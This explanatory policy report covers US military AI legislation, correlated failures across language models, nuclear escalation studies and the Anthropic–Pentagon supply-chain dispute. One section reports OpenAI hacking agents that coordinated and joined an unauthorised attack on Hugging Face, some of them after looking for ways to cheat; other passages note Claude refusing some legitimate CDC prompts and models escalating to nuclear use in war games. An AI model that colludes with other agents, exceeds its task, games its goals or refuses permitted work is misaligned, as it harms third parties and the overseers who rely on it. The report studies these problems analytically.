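The nuclear ban is absolute but narrow. It doesn't stop the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. Nor does it stop AI from shaping what a president believes. If software wrongly reported 100 incoming missiles and the president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but on the basis of the software's error. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's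 decision as well as carrying it out.

The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed". Another section would require annual briefings on GenAI.mil, with figures on users, prompt length, follow-up questions and which models people choose. The briefings wouldn't have to cover how often the answers are wrong or how often users notice, though the Pentagon could add this. A separate assessment would cover the effect of AI on warfighters' skills.

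The bill would favour buying from several vendors unless this is infeasible or endangers national security. It would also require contracts that let the government move its data and models elsewhere. From January 2028, the Pentagon would have to publish an annual report on concentration in the AI market.

### The House text and the bill's prospects

The House version contains less on human judgement. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text includes sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying new models rapidly and updating the policy on autonomous systems. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* also describes the House bill as mandating policy updates. An instruction to update a policy leaves the Pentagon much freer than a statute that lists what each system must do.

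The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate on the committee's bill had failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and got 50, with 46 against. War on the Rocks attributes the defeat to Democrats' protest against the war with Iran, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have.

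By mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expected the defence bill and the final military spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. But in early December negotiators were discussing a stopgap that would postpone the spending decision until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Both versions of the defence bill expire on 3 January 2027, so the bill will probably die if it has to wait for a full spending agreement.

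The Senate's AI provisions could still come back. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, whose bill with Chris Coons supplied most of the text, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Reports from the companies

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would apply to suppliers rather than military users. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. These companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. At least once every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

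A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, starting when it discovers that the problem is material. A company that took a month to decide whether a problem was material could therefore report it five weeks after first noticing it.

The $100 million threshold would spare small start-ups the paperwork, but a small company's model can end up in an important system. The Pentagon would learn about faults in a model from the reports, which could help officials decide when to withdraw it or warn its users. The reports wouldn't show whether the officers using the model have time to check its output. The Senate defence bill has a section with a very similar title, so nearly the same reporting rules could also become law through that bill.

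### Who could enforce such rules

An administration can revise or waive its own directive, and even statutes depend largely on the executive to carry them out. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power and has sometimes refused to follow congressional directions. Congress can respond by withholding money, investigating, or impeaching officials. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This is a mild penalty, but Congress is far more likely to use it than to cut off money for weapons during a war.

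Courts are unlikely to provide the missing enforcement. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a case by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The court held that judges could not second-guess the president's decision to attack. People harmed by an AI-assisted strike abroad would probably face the same obstacle. Courts do hear contract disputes, as Anthropic's lawsuits show, but those cases protect suppliers rather than the people under attack.

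Much therefore depends on officials inside the Pentagon. Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office reduced from 94 staff to about 45 and ended its contractor support. In his memorandum, he cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions, and he forecast savings of more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

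If the review was right, the military services could do most of the testing themselves with little loss of safety. But they also want the systems in use quickly, and Hegseth's 30-day rule adds to the pressure to move fast. Under the Senate bill, the smaller office would have to test AI systems against enemies who adapt, which takes repeated trials and specialists who can play the enemy well.

The offices for reducing civilian harm have also lost support. A 2022 law required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had about 30 staff and studied how the military could avoid killing civilians. In March 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close it, along with the policy office that worked on the same problem. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a detailed reason for the closures or the number of posts that remain, though Hegseth has argued that restrictive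 rules of engagement in general get in the way of fighting. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine nevertheless puts more emphasis on civilian harm. The Senate bill would require a report on how far the Pentagon has carried out its own instruction on civilian harm.

Congress may press harder from January. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony and a revived investigations subcommittee, Greenberg Traurig reports. Without a new law, members could ask how many recommendations reviewers rejected and how long they spent on each.

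### Britain and the United Nations

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is no more exact than the American phrase. But Britain's 2024 military rulebook on AI, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so it applies to planning and targeting software. Britain has also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control.

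The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states want international regulation or a ban on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the result. Even a successful treaty might not affect systems like Maven, because the group's 2025 working text covered only weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention.

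## Do different AI models fail independently?

The Senate's bill would favour buying AI from several vendors, and the Pentagon already has agreements with eight companies. A second model is useful as a backup, or as a check on the first, only if the two don't fail at the same time or make the same mistakes.

Suppose three systems each fail 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.0125 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of each system's failures come from a cause that hits all three at once. That cause makes all three fail together about 3 per cent of the time (0.6 × 5 per cent), which is 240 times as often as if their failures were unrelated. Adding more systems that share the same cause of failure would not bring the figure below 3 per cent.

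Engineers have long relied on spare parts because two pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that a spare program therefore adds little protection if its design faults show up at the same time as the original's.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

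One way to make software more reliable is to have separate programmers write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

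Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times in the million tests. It happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. Students who had never spoken to each other had made the same subtle errors. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

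Using several versions can still improve reliability, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude otherwise. If three of their 27 programs, chosen at random, had voted on each test, they would have lacked a correct majority about 37 times in a million, while the average program failed about 700 times in a million. Voting would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but the rate would still have been more than 30 times what independence predicts.

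An institution can't always determine by testing how far its AI models are from failing independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion trials without a joint failure.

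Cost kept most developers from writing several versions of the same program. Language models have made code cheap enough that people are trying the idea again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they may contain the same misunderstandings, much as the students' programs did.

### The same wrong answers

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 of them, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Among another 349 models, on questions that mostly had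 ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent is how often two models gave the same answer on questions they had both got wrong. The example above instead assumed that most failures hit all the systems together. If two models each err independently 5 per cent of the time, they are both wrong 0.25 per cent of the time and, at a 60 per cent match rate, give the same wrong answer only 0.15 per cent of the time. The match rate matters because a user who sees two different answers knows that something is wrong, but may take two identical wrong answers as confirmation.

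Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Company names can be a poor guide to whether two models fail independently. One Google model and one from the start-up Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

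Errors in the tests may explain part of the trend among accurate models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer, and such questions make up a growing share of the misses as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Some of those questions could well have wrong official answers.

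A newer study, Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), covers 38 models and ten tests. Even after correcting for questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, the researchers found that the models shared more wrong answers than chance would explain. They also used compression software to compare how the models write. Two models share patterns of writing if their answers compress much better together than separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that differed most. Pairs that wrote more alike shared more errors on all ten tests, but the link was clear on only four of them individually.

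### Judges, votes and forecasts

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

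Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that errors grew more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers. They call this a risk for AI oversight, because people may come to rely on AI judges just as those judges become more likely to miss the same errors. The models they tested are now old, and they examined the causes only briefly.

Letting models vote doesn't solve the problem either. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but somebody would still have to know which model to believe, and 15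 random guesses among four options would include the right answer about as often.

Under a standard forecasting formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families about 2.2. At a correlation of 0.40, even a thousand models would be worth no more than 2.5.

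Some well-known models may be closer to each other than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It puts the usual correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

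### When a better tool makes the group worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of a group's decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

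Suppose two firms are hiring and one applicant is outstanding. The algorithm has a 90 per cent chance of ranking her first, and each firm's own panel has a 75 per cent chance. If a ranking doesn't put her first, it puts her too low to be hired. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her 90 per cent of the time. If both use their panels, one of them hires her almost 94 per cent of the time, because they lose her only when both panels miss her. But if both use the algorithm, neither has a reason to go back to its panel, because a firm whose rival uses the algorithm hires her 45 per cent of the time with the algorithm and about 41 per cent of the time with its panel.

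The theorem generalises this. Whatever the accuracy of the human panels, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off on average. It requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on the same list.
- A firm that chooses second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate list.

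The theorem doesn't mean that every better algorithm does harm. The algorithm in the example would beat the two panels if it were 95 per cent accurate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the losses in this general kind of hiring market, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues with real résumés, firms made the best hires when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than a random mix of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this. Firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

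The same arithmetic would apply to two headquarters searching for one hidden missile launcher. Each would want the best search software, but if both used it on the same images, both would miss the launcher whenever the software did.

### Where shared errors come from

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that many websites repeat can end up in every model. Most developers also use the same basic architecture and then adjust the model according to which answers people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that errors were more alike among models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture might not be enough to make the errors differ.

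Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its own R1 model. A buyer who chose one of each for variety would have had two models trained on the same R1 output.

An attack on one model may work on others as well. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models whose weights they could not access. The strings worked on GPT-4 roughly half the time but only about 2 per cent of the time on Claude 2. Developers have since changed their defences, but the gap suggests that a second model can sometimes be a real obstacle to an attacker.

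Other causes lie outside the models, such as a cloud service they share or an outdated database like the one behind the Minab strike.

### Do they all escalate?

A shared tendency to escalate would be especially dangerous in models that advise commanders. In early war games between fictional countries, most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In a simulated conflict between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts.

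In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and at most they reduced the level of violence. Otherwise the models differed a good deal. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. A tester who had tried only open-ended games would have thought one model safe because it seemed passive in them, but it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

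*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest recent study. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). On escalation, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed by more than chance, but no pair did on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

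Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers. The lack of any concessions in Payne's games may therefore be partly due to their design, in which two leaders competed to win. But Jensen and colleagues made the models choose from a fixed list, which may also have shaped the answers, and their questions have no correct answers, so errors can't be counted. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies.

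Models that escalate at different rates may still escalate in many of the same situations. Suppose one model chooses a nuclear threat or strike in 8 scenarios out of 100 and another does so in 23. If their choices were unrelated, both would do so in about two scenarios, but all 8 could also be among the 23. In that case, using the second model to check the first would catch none of the first model's nuclear recommendations.

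Disagreement between models can also be random. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. A headquarters that got different advice from two models would need to ask each several times before treating the difference as meaningful.

### Many copies of one model

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI gave it access to the agents' records. Agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway, partly to help the others.

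Most of the other 500 agents weren't active in the shared discussion when the attack gathered pace, so they can't all be counted as refusing. Of the 533 agents already active there before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. That gives little reason to hope that a few dissenting copies would hold back the rest.

It still doesn't measure how often copies fail independently. The agents were in contact, so one agent's decision could influence the next. Most ran on one internal OpenAI model, but some ran on others. The 1,200 agents were also a small part of the total, and an unusual one, since many had received an impossible task and were already looking for ways to cheat.

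### What a second model still adds

Shared errors reduce the value of a second model, but an institution can measure by how much. Suppose an army tests two models on 1,000 old reports with known answers. Model A gets 50 wrong and Model B gets 80 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four reports. Suppose both are instead wrong on 30, and give the same wrong answer on 18 of those, matching the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues found. The models would then disagree on 82 reports. If a person reviewed all 82 and settled each one correctly, 18 errors would get through, down from 50 with Model A alone.

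A less accurate model can be the better checker. If Model C gets 100 reports wrong but shares only 10 of those errors with Model A, and the two give the same wrong answer on 6, then 6 errors get through. A person would have to review 134 reports, instead of 82 with Model B. An army that chose its second model by overall accuracy would pick B without learning that C lets fewer errors through.

The institution also has to decide what the system does while the person reviews a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two different programs and disconnected if their results differed too much, since the crew could still land safely. A similar system on Swedish railways turned the signals red. A strike on a fixed building can usually wait as well. But a Patriot crew with a minute to decide has no safe default, because holding fire can be as deadly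 as firing.

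## When a supplier refuses, is cut off or halts its service

Comparing two models' answers works only while both are available. An institution can lose a model in four ways: the supplier may refuse to allow a use the institution wants, a government may ban the supplier, the supplier may halt the model over a safety concern, or the service may break down.

Contract disputes, outages and bans each need different preparation. Contract disputes tend to build over months. Outages come without warning but usually end within hours, and a ban can be permanent. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began as a disagreement over terms and ended in a ban, and court records document it unusually well.

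### The demand for "all lawful uses"

From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

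In the autumn of 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Emil Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months from December.

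Amodei gave a different main reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy location data from a broker and read public posts without a warrant, and a model could combine this data into profiles of millions of people, which no human staff could do. A promise to obey the law might therefore not prevent mass surveillance. More reliable models could resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but his objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed.

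Hegseth's January strategy memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to those systems and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

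Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran a day later.

### Removing Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Many civilian agencies had almost no time to switch. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on 2 March, three days after the order, but an institution needs that information before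 it loses a system. A federal court in California suspended the bans on 26 March, but did not require any agency to resume using Claude.

Replacing Claude in the military was slow. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago", Vincent reports.

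The BBC's sources, as summarised by TVN24, gave a different account. They said the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering in the week before it confirmed it had stopped. They also said staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. Both accounts could be true if the last uses were outside Maven. But El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude*, which also draws on the BBC, links the delay to Claude's close integration with Maven.

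The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about seven months after the order and a month after its own deadline. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told the BBC that the delay showed how hard these systems can be to remove once integrated.

Seven months is a rough guide to how long another replacement would take. The Pentagon had three other frontier developers to turn to, and Amodei had offered to help with the move, which may have sped it up. But the Pentagon was also fighting a war, and some staff may have kept Claude because they preferred it, which may have slowed the move down. A completed migration also doesn't mean that the new models do the work as well. Michael reported that users were satisfied, but that doesn't show whether the replacements make more mistakes.

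The Pentagon could take seven months because Anthropic could not switch off the copies it was using. The California court found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and could not see what users asked. A new version needed fresh testing and the department's approval. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government's lawyers later stopped defending that claim. The company could still withhold its next model. That is a real loss when the lead in AI changes every few weeks, but a headquarters would have time to adapt.

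### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts and sued in both on 9 March.

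The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the second law, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

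On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts or hacks and did not cover open disagreement about a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

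On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training in restrictions that stopped it from performing certain tasks. The government did not need to show hostile intent, he found, because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

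Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" has to take its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The law firm analysis in the National Law Review goes further and suggests that a software company could count as a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

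Henderson's reading better fits the statute's list of hostile acts, but the majority's better fits the contrast between "any person" and "adversary". That difference in wording can largely reconcile the two rulings, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found that Anthropic had no bad motive.

The courts did disagree about retaliation, though both cited the Pentagon's continued pursuit of a deal. Lin took it as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, that "we are very close here". The D.C. Circuit reasoned that because the department was still willing to do business after years of Anthropic's advocacy, the dispute was over the contract, not the company's opinions.

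Lin's injunction and the second designation both remain in place, and the designation is enough to keep Claude out of defence contracts. It bars contractors from using Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude, an example raised in the National Law Review. Some firms may drop Claude altogether to be safe.

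Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October. The Vanguard USA lists its four arguments:

- The majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor.
- Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a response.
- The ruling conflicts with the circuit's own precedents on due process.
- The majority ignored evidence of retaliation.

On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, but on the small basis of three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed pro-executive rulings.

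### A human check or a private veto

Neither court had to decide whether a supplier ought to limit what an army does with its product. The argument for such limits starts from the gaps in US law on military AI and in its enforcement. Because of those gaps, permitting "all lawful uses" rules out very little, and the government is usually the first to interpret what is lawful. As software takes over work that soldiers and officials could have refused to do, the software's maker may be one of the few parties left who can refuse.

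The maker also knows things about the model that its users don't. Amodei told Michael that he based his proposals on Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not trying to second-guess the military. The two limits were narrow and known in advance. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it would have helped the Pentagon move to another supplier.

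The opposing argument is that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this argument and adds that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on vital technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit at that stage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote after the April ruling that control of the military belongs to its commanders and "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports.

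Voters can remove a president, and Congress can withhold money, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's board. People who like Anthropic's two limits might not like the next company's. A supplier with large sales in China could refuse to help defend Taiwan, and the principle that protects Anthropic would protect that supplier too.

Delay is another serious objection. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If the limit on autonomous warfare covered missile defence, a ship's crew with seconds to react could not make that call. The record doesn't show that any such request was ever needed, and an exception agreed in advance for missile defence would avoid the problem.

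Some of the government's worry about Claude applied to AI in general. At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon's other language models are also black boxes, and by the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

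Anthropic's limits were only a partial human check. The company was willing to refuse and knew its model well, but it couldn't see how the military used Claude or stop that use. It would have learned that an officer had put Claude to a forbidden use only if somebody told it, and could then have complained, sued or withheld its next model. Because the limits in the contract were promises by the Pentagon, they offered less protection than their supporters suggest and gave Anthropic less of a veto than Hegseth claimed.

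A refusal that a company trains into the model is stronger, because it works even when no one at the company knows about the request, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. An intelligence officer with an urgent question might not have time to wait for a fix.

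A supplier's limit also matters more when the supplier is hard to replace. While Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, a refusal by Anthropic could have delayed some work for months. Once other companies accept the Pentagon's terms, the same refusal mostly means that Anthropic loses a contract. A limit strong enough to prevent an abuse is therefore strong enough to obstruct a lawful operation. Defenders of such limits can reply that a limit forces officials to say openly what they want to do, even if a rival will waive it. The public did learn a good deal from this dispute, but it also led to a penalty that may deter other suppliers from refusing.

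One can accept the government's position on vetoes and still reject that penalty. Lawfare argues that the government can drop a vendor under ordinary procurement law, and Just Security says the government abused a power meant to protect the most sensitive military systems by using it to settle an ideological dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon replies that ending its own contract would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This matters in practice because Claude reached many users through Palantir. Lin answers that ordinary rules already appear to cover subcontractors.

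Congress could settle the question for both sides by writing the two limits into law or rejecting them. The rule would then come from elected representatives, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers.

### Other interruptions

A supplier has much more power when it runs the service itself, as SpaceX does with its satellite internet service, Starlink. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Reuters' sources said that at least 100 terminals lost service, that troops lost contact with each other and with their drones, and that an attempt to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, one executive changed the course of a lawful operation while it was under way, which is much closer to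 a veto than anything Anthropic could have done.

An ordinary fault had a similar effect on 24 July 2025. Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours, and SpaceX blamed internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and that units had to carry out missions without live video. A network that is down for two and a half hours a year is still available 99.97 per cent of the time, but that figure does not measure the danger to a unit under attack during the outage, especially when every neighbouring unit has lost the same service.

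In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, while continuing other work for the Israeli military. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first report. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft was able to enforce its terms, but the unit could continue the surveillance on another company's cloud.

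The two AI suspensions of 2026 are less clear. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for roughly 18 days. According to a headline in El Colombiano, an American order blocked Anthropic's most advanced models. If the headline refers to Fable 5, the suspension was a government ban rather than the company's own safety halt, but a headline isn't enough to establish which agency gave the order or why.

In September OpenAI said it would pause tool use by its most capable models. Tools let a model search, run code or act in other software. Without them a model can still draft a report, but an agent that files requests or updates a database stops working. The Pentagon had recently added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil and Maven, and it is unclear whether the pause affected users of either.

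| What happened | Warning | Duration | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on Claude at the Pentagon | Six months | Still in force in November 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, after months of work |
| Ban on Claude at civilian agencies | Hours to days at many agencies | About four weeks, until a court suspended it | Other models, if the agency had any ready |
| Reported Starlink shutdown, 2022 | None reported | Not established | Inadequate, according to Reuters' sources |
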